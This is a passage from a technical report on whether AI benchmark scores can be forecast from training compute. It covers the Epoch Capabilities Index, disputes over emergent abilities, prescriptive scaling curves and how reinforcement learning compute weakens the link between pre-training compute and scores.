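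The agent result is impressive, and it is good evidence that one set of scores predicts another. But the inputs included GPT-4's own scores on seven standard tests, so the result does not show that anyone could have predicted GPT-4's agent scores from its training compute.

The method can also compare ways of using the same model. On the grade-school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve for models that answer directly and another for models prompted to write out their reasoning first (chain-of-thought prompting). By their formulas, increasing compute from that of Llama 2 7B to that of Llama 2 70B raises the score from about 6% to 17% with direct answers, and from about 17% to 61% with written reasoning.

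### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Principal component analysis needs scores for nearly every model on nearly every benchmark. These are hard to collect across several years of progress, because old benchmarks become too easy for new models and new benchmarks are too hard for old ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a project of Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, used a method that works with missing scores. Its dataset had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

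The method resembles item response theory, which educational researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Each model has one capability number A, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a:

logit(s) = a × (A − D)

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Two models that never took the same test can still share a scale, because other models link their tests together.

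This method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI updates as new results arrive. The index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI adjusts benchmark scores to remove what a model could get by guessing, and lowers the maximum score for benchmarks with known errors. It found errors in 43% of the problems in the main tiers of the first version of FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, so it counts a raw score of 57% as perfect. The ECI scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score has no meaning on its own, and scores can shift slightly when new data arrive.

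Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the effect of slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. A rise in the index from 140 to 150 lifts the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which tests unusual machine-learning problems, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. ARC-AGI separates models near that difficulty much better, but it saturates sooner.

A near-perfect score therefore gives only a rough position on the scale. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on the index, estimates this uncertainty for FrontierMath's hardest tier. In its simplified model, a score of 50% implies an index value of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4.

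To test the formula, Ho and colleagues divided their scores into ten parts and predicted each part from the other nine. R² was 0.86, and the root-mean-square error was about ten percentage points. This error is larger than those in the back-tests of single benchmarks, but the method also had to cover tests as different as geography from photographs and software engineering. Most of the models with hidden scores also had known scores, so the test shows little about how well the formula predicts scores for models that nobody has evaluated.

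A single score per model misses some differences in what models are good at. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and worse on GeoBench, the geography test. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Cybersecurity needs its own index because the general collection contains almost no tests of it. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* adds 34 cybersecurity tests to build that index.

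### From capability to compute

Epoch AI uses no information about compute or release dates when it estimates capability. This makes the index useful for a compute-to-score mapping, because any relationship between capability and compute comes from the data. Ho and colleagues described that relationship as

A = k × ln C + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the training recipe. The paper estimates k from three families of Meta models, because the models within each family share a recipe. It gets 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, with an average of 0.168. On the paper's original scale, ten times the compute therefore adds about 0.39 units, roughly the gap between GPT-4 and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

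They then calculated b for each model and found that it rose by about 0.30 units a year among leading models. Better recipes therefore cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about six each year (e^(0.297/0.168)). Plausible values range from no improvement to a factor of 50, depending on the family used to estimate k.

Ho and colleagues also fitted one line through all the models with known compute, and k rose to 0.22 because that line also includes gains from the better recipes of later models. A forecaster who used this line would overstate the effect of extra compute by about 30% compared with the within-family average.

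Even models released at almost the same time can reach similar capability with very different amounts of training compute. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and used about a fifth of the compute, yet its estimated capability was slightly higher (2.65 against 2.51). There are few such comparisons at the frontier because training-compute figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones, according to a reply under Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

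### What does a single number measure?

In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures the trait it is supposed to measure. Kearns argues that current measures of AI ability fall short of this standard because the dominant component in benchmark scores largely reflects model size. In the BIG-Bench Hard data, the first principal component explained at least 73% of the variation in all of Kearns's fits. In a typical fit, a curve based on parameter count accounted for 53% of the differences between models on that component.

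Kearns's second objection is that principal component analysis treats all variation in scores as ability, even variation caused by the quirks of a single test, such as confusing instructions. The thesis proposes a "structured capabilities model" with several abilities, model size as an explicit input, and a separate error term for each test. In the standard model without these changes, one dominant factor explains 72% of the shared variation, while the new model has three large factors that explain 41%, 36% and 14%.

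Converting the scores to logits, rather than adding model size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Kearns made both changes at once, but a version with logits and without model size gave almost the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The index already uses logits.

The comparison of predictions is also inconclusive. Kearns hid one task at a time, fitted each method to the weakest 80% of models on that task, and predicted the scores of the rest. The average squared error, measured in logits, was 1.16 for the new model and 1.47 for the principal components, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). One task, on ordering events in time, accounts for about 70% of the gap. Predicting from model size alone gave an error of 3.56, so the principal components must contain much information beyond size.

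Kearns tested only multiple-choice tasks from one benchmark, and calls the results only a tenuous criticism of using observational scaling laws to predict larger models in a family. The objection matters more for calling a component "reasoning" than for predicting a score, since an ability measure that rises with scale is useful to a compute forecaster. The current index also partly addresses Kearns's complaint about test quirks, because Epoch AI now estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark.

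*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* criticises the units of the index. It argues that modelling assumptions fix the index's intervals, as they do for IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 need not be the same improvement as a rise from 85 to 100. It adds that people design benchmarks around the models available at the time, so an apparent acceleration in the index may be an artifact of measurement. The choice of units matters little for converting one set of scores into another, but it matters a lot for extending a straight line of capability against log compute, because a line that is straight on one scale may bend on another.

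Adding axes can describe models in more detail, but it can also make the estimates less stable. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) has separate axes for skills such as agentic work and fluid intelligence. By its estimates, leading models were reaching the level of a skilled generalist on agentic tasks in summer 2026, and had probably passed average people but not experts on fluid intelligence. However, four of the ten runs reached a second solution, which moved the projected dates for matching people by months to years.

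### Models that nobody has tested

A dated forecast concerns a model that does not exist yet. It has no scores to turn into components or an index value, so the forecaster has to start from compute and guess the quality of the recipe. In terms of Ho and colleagues' formula, the chance of score s for a model with compute c at date t is

P(s | c, t) = Σ P(s | A = k × ln c + b) × P(b | t), summed over possible recipe qualities b

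The index gives the first factor, the chance of a score given a capability. The second factor is a forecast of how good recipes will be at that date. Past benchmark scores can only suggest a trend, and the trend can change. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line fitted to data up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's models, probably because developers then widely adopted reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

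The uncertainty in the trend is large enough to dominate a forecast. If the logit of a benchmark score rises by 1 for each tenfold increase in compute, and a model scores 50% today, then a model trained next year with the same compute and a recipe six times as efficient should score 69%. It would score 50% with no gain in efficiency and 85% with a fiftyfold gain. This range reflects uncertainty only in the average rate of progress, and individual developers will fall above or below that average.

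Equivalent compute can't replace a model's actual training compute, because it is calculated from the model's scores. In the invented example, someone might place the new model at 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and find that its 73% on the third benchmark fits the curve at that level. That would show that the model's scores agree with one another, but it would not test a timeline model's forecast of compute, because the developer used only a tenth as much.

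## Do some abilities appear too abruptly to be predicted from compute?

On some tasks, benchmark scores stay near chance over several orders of magnitude of training compute and then rise steeply. Strict scoring and wide gaps between the models researchers can compare cause much of this abruptness. Small models may also fail because they have not learned the test's format. Finer measures often improve steadily before the score does, although in some experiments they stay flat too. While every available model still scores near chance, forecasters can't predict when the rise will come from compute and scores alone.

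### The case for emergence

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They conclude that extrapolating from the smaller models could not predict such an ability. Their main evidence is eight tasks from earlier studies, covering five model families. Each prompt included a few solved examples before the question. Scores stayed near chance up to some amount of compute, then rose well above chance.

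| Task | Model family | Compute at which scores rose above chance (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² |
| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite false answers | Gopher (DeepMind) | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context, whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM (Google) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

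Scores that stay at chance as compute grows are weak evidence that more compute won't help, as the Word in Context benchmark shows. The largest GPT-3 model scored at chance on it, and so did Chinchilla, a DeepMind model trained with about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested training a different kind of model of similar size. PaLM later beat chance without any such change, using about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

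Each threshold in the table applies to a particular model family. GPT-3 models began to do arithmetic at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, while Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, although LaMDA and GPT-3 models with more than twice as many parameters and more compute did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data may be one reason. The thresholds are also imprecise because the models are so far apart in size. The second-largest PaLM model used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and the largest used about eight times as much, so the rise on Word in Context could have begun anywhere between them.

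### How strict scoring turns steady progress into a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. For example, if a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes all L steps with probability pᴸ. On a 20-step task, a model that is 90% accurate per step succeeds 12% of the time, compared with 36% at 95% accuracy and 82% at 99%.

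Suppose per-step accuracy follows a sigmoid in log compute. It is 50% at 10²² FLOP, and its logit rises by 1 with each tenfold increase in compute.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Steps right | Average mistakes in 20 steps | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 50% | 10 | 0.0001% |
| 10²³ | 73% | 5.4 | 0.2% |
| 10²⁴ | 88% | 2.4 | 8% |
| 10²⁵ | 95% | 0.9 | 38% |
| 10²⁶ | 98% | 0.4 | 70% |

Per-step accuracy improves fastest at the start, when the model completes almost no tasks. At 10²³ FLOP, a 200-question benchmark would record no successes about two times in three. A sigmoid fitted to the task completion rates at 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP would predict 79% at 10²⁵, about twice the true figure of 38%. A sigmoid fitted to per-step accuracy would predict 95% per step, which gives the correct 38% when raised to the 20th power.

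The steps in real problems are not independent, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge. For example, a model may correct an earlier mistake. Benchmarks also mix easy and hard problems, so scores rise over a wider range of compute than the table shows.

To test their explanation, they ran four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When only exactly correct answers counted, the ability to produce four- or five-digit answers seemed to appear suddenly. When they rescored the same answers by the number of token changes needed to correct them, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact answers.

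Schaeffer et al. (2023) examined the BIG-Bench tasks that other researchers had labelled emergent. More than 92% of the cases appeared under two metrics, one that gives credit only for an exact match with the reference answer and one that gives credit only if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. This is weaker evidence that the metrics cause the jumps if most BIG-Bench tasks use them anyway. In a more direct check, they rescored LaMDA models on tasks where the models' multiple-choice scores had jumped. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. Some jumps could also appear by chance, because BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families, which makes some 88,000 combinations.

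Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo claim that some published cases of emergence are artifacts of the metric, but they do not deny that real emergence exists. Wei and colleagues had already considered the metric explanation and found it incomplete, partly because jumps also occur on classification tasks, which have no chain of steps. Multiple-choice scoring can still produce a jump on these tasks, because the model gets no credit for a question until it ranks the correct option first. If it crosses that threshold on many questions at a similar scale, the score rises quickly.

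*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that the dispute also depends on how well a metric reflects mastery of the task. Someone who needs a 20-step job finished may get little value from a model that makes one mistake every time, so for that person the rise from 8% to 70% in the table is a real change. Both sides accept that a reported score can jump while a finer measure improves steadily. They disagree about how many published jumps are of this kind and which measure better represents the ability.

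### Why wrong answers make accuracy harder to predict

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the point at which a multiple-choice score loses the regularity of the loss. The score on one question is the end of a short chain of calculations:

1. The model assigns a log likelihood to the correct answer. This is the logarithm of the answer's probability among everything the model could have written next.
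2. Exponentiating the log likelihood gives the probability itself.
3. Dividing by the total probability of all the listed options gives the correct answer's share among the choices.
4. If that share is the largest, the question scores 1. Otherwise it scores 0.

They ran five model families, with models of up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they measured how strongly the result at each stage correlated with training compute within a family. On ARC Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the log-likelihood stage. After the division in step 3, only about 40% did. The final conversion to right or wrong reduced the correlations further, and the other benchmarks had the same pattern.

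The division weakens the link because it makes the result depend on the wrong answers too. The table gives an invented example of three models of increasing size answering the same four-option question.

| Model | Probability of correct answer | Strongest wrong answer | Other two wrong answers together | Correct answer's share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 40% | Right |
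| Medium | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 33% | Wrong |
| Large | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 75% | Right |

The probability of the correct answer rises steadily, as a scaling law would predict, but the score goes from 1 to 0 and back to 1. A forecaster could not have predicted these scores from the first column of probabilities alone. On the real benchmarks, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers usually rise together as compute grows. One likely reason is that a model learns what a plausible answer looks like before it learns which one is true. But when the correct answer had a given probability, the probability of the wrong answers still varied by many orders of magnitude.

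They argue that averaging over many questions does not remove the problem. Accuracy depends on whether any wrong answer is more probable than the correct one, so shifts of probability from one wrong answer to another need not cancel out across questions. But Krajewski and colleagues' errors of about two points show that average scores can be quite predictable over short extrapolations when the training recipe stays fixed. The split of probability among wrong answers probably matters most on tests where the correct answer and the most probable wrong answer are close on many questions, as they may be when models are just starting to beat chance.

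These results weaken the earlier advice to switch to a continuous metric. The Brier score is continuous, but it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers, and it correlated with compute about as weakly as the correct answer's share of the probability did. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest fitting a separate curve for every wrong answer to every question, but they have not shown that these curves extrapolate well.

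### Does the underlying ability improve smoothly?

Wei and colleagues measured the loss on the correct answers for six emergent BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved among small models whose scores were still flat. This supports the view that ability grows gradually before scores show it, but they add that it does not explain why the scores jump or at what scale. However, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks on which even metrics that give partial credit rose sharply, including modular arithmetic, the periodic table, French-English translation and converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling.

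*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) provides more evidence for a real threshold. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 tasks. Models with the same pre-training loss scored about the same, regardless of their size or the amount of training text. On eight tasks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On MMLU, GSM8K and two Chinese counterparts, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb.

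Du and colleagues then replaced accuracy with continuous metrics on MMLU and its Chinese counterpart. The probability of the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached 2.2. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this was not progress on the task. A model that knows nothing and gives each of four options 25% has a Brier score of

(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

Lower Brier scores are better. A model that puts 70% on a wrong answer and 10% on each of the others scores 1.32, and it can improve to 0.75 just by spreading its guesses evenly. Until the loss reached 2.2, the models did no better than 0.75. Some of the smooth improvement in LaMDA's Brier scores could also come from spreading guesses more evenly.

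*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, which shifted together in small models. It presents this as a sign of real reorganisation inside the model. These results may not carry over to much larger models, and a change in vocabulary is very different from the abilities that benchmarks test.

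A different explanation is that small models have some of the required knowledge but can't express it in the way the test demands. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examined 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At equal compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers suspected that developers of the newer models had included more training material resembling the tests, such as question-and-answer text, which is legitimate, unlike training on the test questions themselves.

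To compare older and newer models more evenly, researchers gave every model the same extra training before testing it, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The gap between older and newer models shrank to half a point on both tests. Some older models that had scored at chance gained ten points or more. The more of this training the models received, the less abruptly scores rose with compute, and MMLU scores began to improve at a much smaller scale.

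In a second experiment, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the format of ARC Challenge. The standard version tests which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, and newer models had no advantage on it. When the test instead listed all the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, newer models did better. So part of what seemed to emerge on MMLU was probably the skill of answering multiple-choice questions.

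Format alone can't explain why MMLU scores didn't improve from the start. Du and colleagues also tested their models on RACE, a reading comprehension benchmark with multiple-choice questions in a format much like MMLU's, and those scores did. They attribute the difference to difficulty, because RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer, while MMLU requires broad knowledge. The GSM8K result is also ambiguous, because training on 600,000 mathematics problems may teach a model to reason as well as reveal what it could already do.

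Researchers therefore still don't know whether abilities themselves grow smoothly, and the answer may differ from task to task. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests reasonable tests for claims of emergence. A claim is stronger if the jump still appears with a different metric, with a different prompt and within separate subsets of the questions, and if researchers can find a mechanism inside the model that explains it. Few published jumps have passed all of these tests.

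### Can a jump be forecast from models still near zero?

Ruan and colleagues tested whether performance was predictable on four tasks Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. When a study has only about five models spread over many orders of magnitude, even a smooth but steep sigmoid looks like a sudden jump. Ruan and colleagues got more closely spaced data points by using models from many families, placed on a common scale by their ability on standard benchmarks.

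For the two language tasks, they fitted on 47 weaker models and checked on 30 stronger ones, as in their other tests. On the arithmetic tasks, too many of the weaker models already had almost perfect scores, which would have made the prediction trivial. So they fitted only on models trained with at most about 2.1 × 10²² FLOP, a quarter of the usual limit, and removed GSM8K from the benchmarks used to measure ability.

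The ability measures predicted the stronger models' scores well on all four tasks, while predictions from raw FLOP had much larger errors. In many cases, curves fitted only to models scoring slightly above chance located the point where scores begin to rise above it. Ruan and colleagues also registered their formulas in May 2024, and by September, 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, had scored close to the predictions.

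This is good evidence that these four jumps were steep but smooth curves, and weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted when they would happen. The method needs a model's results on the standard benchmarks, so it doesn't predict when a model that can answer Persian questions will arrive. Compute-based timeline models forecast compute, which was the input that predicted poorly.

Du and colleagues' threshold offers another route, because loss is easier to forecast than accuracy. For a fixed amount of training text, they take the loss of a model with N parameters to be

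L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that would remain in an infinitely large model, and N₀ and α are constants. If an ability appears once the loss falls below a threshold η, it appears at

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

This turns the problem into finding η, and the answer is very sensitive to it. For example, if L∞ is 1.7 and α is 0.2, a threshold of 2.1 instead of 2.2 requires a model three times as large. Researchers can measure η only after some models have passed it, and its value applies to only one training corpus and one tokenizer. Du and colleagues add that further thresholds at larger scales are not guaranteed.

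Using one model family's compute threshold for an ability to predict another's causes a moderate error. Arithmetic appeared in GPT-3 and LaMDA at compute levels that differed by a factor of about five (0.7 orders of magnitude), which is an error of about eight months if effective compute grows tenfold a year. Prediction is much worse when no model has beaten chance, because the data then show only that the threshold lies beyond the largest model so far. Fitting a sigmoid to scores near zero does not help, as the failed forecast for the Qwen models on AIME showed.

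Patel and colleagues look for a signal in models that still fail. Their proxy metrics are based on the fact that a model may recognise the next step of a good solution even when it can't solve the problem itself. They feed the model an expert's written solution and record how well its predictions match the expert's text at each token. One measure is how often the expert's token is among the model's five most likely guesses. Some versions give extra weight to rare tokens, or to places where the model is unsure. Combining ten measures with eight weightings gives 80 proxies, and the researchers choose among them using existing data.

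Very small models can help predict how well a much larger one will perform. Patel and colleagues used models with 4 million to 90 million parameters to rank 25 training corpora by how well a model with a billion parameters would perform after training on each. The best proxy put more than 85% of pairs of corpora in the right order with about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute. Ranking the corpora equally well by the small models' benchmark scores took roughly 10,000 times as much compute as the best proxy.

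Proxies also change smoothly during training. For OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, Patel and colleagues followed proxies on six hard reasoning benchmarks, including AIME and GPQA. They fitted the curve

f(t) = a − b × t^(−c)

to the proxy after t training steps, using the first 350,000 steps, and extrapolated to about four times as much training. The average error was 3% of the range that the proxy covered during training. This suggests that something related to reasoning ability grows steadily in a model whose scores may reveal little.

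To forecast when models will reach a given score, however, researchers must convert the proxy into a score, which still requires models that have scored above chance. Patel and colleagues extrapolated accuracy itself only on multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, not on the hard reasoning tests, and no single proxy worked best in every case. For a test like AIME, it is still unclear how closely a model must follow an expert's solution before it begins to find correct answers by itself.

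## Does pre-training compute still predict scores when training recipes and reasoning time change?

Pre-training compute still predicts well how high open models can score on tests of knowledge and general reasoning. It predicts mathematics scores poorly, because better post-training (everything developers do after pre-training, such as instruction tuning and reinforcement learning) has greatly raised the scores of small models. Leading developers also spend large, mostly unpublished amounts of compute on reinforcement learning and on long reasoning at answer time, and both raise scores without changing the pre-training total.

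### The best score that a compute budget allows

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated how high scores reach at each level of pre-training compute after post-training, rather than how a typical model scores. They used about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly released models, and tested more than 2,000 others themselves. They assigned each model the pre-training compute of its base model, so hundreds of fine-tuned versions can share one value. Meta's Llama 3 8B alone accounts for 633 entries in the main data.

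Their curve is a sigmoid with a floor and a ceiling, fitted to the 98th percentile, the score that 98% of models with a given amount of compute do not exceed. The fit penalizes a model r points above the curve by 0.98r and a model r points below it by only 0.02r. One model ten points above the curve therefore counts as much as 49 models ten points below it, so the curve lies near the top of the data.

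An upper percentile is better than an average for forecasting the best model at a given date, because many fine-tuned models are poor and pull the average down. It is also better than the single highest score, which tends to rise as people try more models and can come from one outlier. For example, one version of Llama 3.2 1B scored 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next best version of the same base model scored 8%. This gap may come from overfitting to the benchmark or from leaked test questions, although Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

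The top score can still differ from the 98th percentile. If n independent models have the same compute, the chance that all of them score at or below the curve is 0.98ⁿ, which is 82% for 10 models and 13% for 100. Only a few companies train at the largest scale, which suggests that the best frontier model should usually fall below the curve. But those companies also tune their models far more carefully than the average leaderboard entrant, which makes a score above the curve more likely.

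To test whether the curves hold for later models, Zhang and colleagues split the leaderboard models into four periods ending in March 2025. They fitted a curve on each period and checked it on the next, grouping the later models by compute and calculating the share of each group that scored below the curve. The calibration error, the average gap between that share and 98%, was 2.2 percentage points for the sigmoid and 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

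That gain is modest, partly because the error measures how many models beat the curve, not how far off its scores were. A flat line runs far above every small model, but no more than 100% of a group can fall below it, so this mistake adds only two points to the error. For the same reason, the 2.2 points are not comparable with the six-point error in Epoch AI's back-tests. The test also covered only amounts of compute that appeared in both periods, which left out the larger models where a flat line would do worst. Still, the top scores of the last few months give a decent forecast for the next few, even without compute data.

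The table gives the fitted 98th percentile at 10²⁴ FLOP and how well the curves carried over to later models.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score at 10²⁴ FLOP | From one period to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge, in a harder version of MMLU | 56.3% | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Stable |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Varied reasoning tasks | 70.0% | Stable |
| MuSR | Reasoning over several steps | 53.5% | Stable |
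| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 82.8% | Some drift |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 53.9% | Steady rise |

### How far the curve has moved

On the four stable benchmarks, the share of later models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On MATH Level 5, more of the later models scored above the curve than expected. The same happened to a lesser degree on IFEval in the earliest comparison.

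Zhang and colleagues also modeled the attainable score by parameter count and release date, using data from 2022 to 2026. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 98th percentile score rose over that period from about 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Denain's data imply a slope of 0.68 logits per order of magnitude of compute. At that slope, matching the 6.2-logit gain on MATH with an unchanged recipe would have taken about nine orders of magnitude more compute.

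That figure overstates the effect of better recipes, because developers can now train a 13-billion-parameter model on much more text, and so with more compute, than they used to. This probably also explains how the MMLU-Pro score of small models could triple while the curve of scores against compute hardly moved. The starting values are also uncertain because they come from the edge of the data.

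Math scores at a given level of pre-training compute drift more than knowledge scores because post-training contributes more to them. On MMLU-Pro, base models scored close to the 98th percentile of fine-tuned models with the same compute, but on MATH Level 5 and IFEval they scored far below it. A model needs pre-training to absorb facts, but it can learn to apply what it knows to a long problem, or to follow formatting instructions, with comparatively little extra training. As post-training methods improve, scores rise with each release in a way that pre-training compute doesn't explain. Release date captures some of this drift, which makes it a strong alternative to compute as a predictor.

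The newly tested models, released between April 2024 and March 2026, support the same conclusion. The curves fitted to the leaderboard still lay above the best new scores on every benchmark except MATH Level 5. On that benchmark, the attainable score rose mainly among models with the most compute, the range that matters for forecasting frontier models. Zhang and colleagues recovered almost the same curves at about 20% of the usual testing cost by choosing which models to test, so a forecaster could refit the curve every few months instead of trusting an old one.

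Compute can stop predicting scores on an older benchmark, even when the curve is refitted. On the first version of the leaderboard, which included GSM8K and TruthfulQA, top scores jumped between the first two periods and had stopped rising by the third. By then, extra compute brought little or no gain on any test except MMLU.

### Reinforcement learning as a second kind of training compute

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, such as a correct answer. RL comes after pre-training, so it leaves the pre-training loss unchanged. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point about the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He regards loss as a good predictor of a model's strength at the end of pre-training, but not after RL.

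Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the same post, gives figures for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
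| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. It has by far the lowest loss of the four models but scores 12 points below o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning (RL). Some of the gain must have another source, because o1 and o3 also reason at length before they answer. Radar Digital adds that the index scores come from different evaluation settings, so small gaps mean little.

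The timing also fits. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index has grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, and the speedup began roughly when reasoning models appeared and leading companies turned to RL.

RL has its own relationship between compute and score. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of one chip's time) measuring it on mathematics problems. They fitted the pass rate R as

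R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

where C is RL compute, R₀ is the pass rate before RL, and A is the highest pass rate the recipe can reach. C_mid is the compute that delivers half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. This is again a sigmoid in log compute, with R₀ as its floor and A as its ceiling. Suppose R₀ is 20%, A is 60%, C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. The pass rate is then 40% after 10,000 GPU-hours, 53% after 50,000 and 56% after 100,000, so the second 50,000 buys only three points.

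With their best recipe, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training an 8-billion-parameter model, and the pass rate at 100,000 was very close to the forecast. A fit to 16,000 GPU-hours on Meta's larger Llama 4 Scout also stayed accurate up to 45,000. These forecasts extended to only two and nearly three times the fitted compute, whereas pre-training forecasts have reached much further.

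Different recipes also had different ceilings. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling, A, from 52% to 61%, while identical runs differed by about two points. Some recipes that looked better at small scale ended up worse at large scale. An outsider who knows how much RL compute a company used, but not its recipe, can't tell which curve the company is on.

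Two other findings make it harder to predict public benchmark scores from RL compute. First, the pass rate came from 1,000 held-out problems in the same collection as the training problems. In runs that trained on small batches, this pass rate kept rising while scores on outside benchmarks stalled early. Second, the larger Scout model overtook the smaller one with a sixth as much RL compute, so how much RL helps depends on the pre-trained model. Khatri and colleagues leave a joint law for pre-training and RL compute to future work.

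### How training compute divides between the two

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL to train R1-Zero, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of pre-training compute. OpenAI raised RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. If RL starts at a share like DeepSeek's, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by only a third, or 0.12 orders of magnitude, but the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by about 3.5. So on a curve of score against total compute, most of the early growth in RL would have been hidden, and compute would then have appeared to surge as RL became the larger part.

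Public evidence on how labs split compute between pre-training and RL in 2026 is thin and mostly qualitative. In January, Kourabi and Patel (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis described the leading labs as focused on scaling up RL while still refining pre-training. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, disclosed using more compute for RL on its model Composer 1.5 than for pre-training the base model. Digital Applied concludes that RL now takes more compute than pre-training at the leading labs. One coding model is weak evidence for this, since a specialised product may need much more RL than a general one. Anthropic has begun to report how it allocates its compute as part of its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

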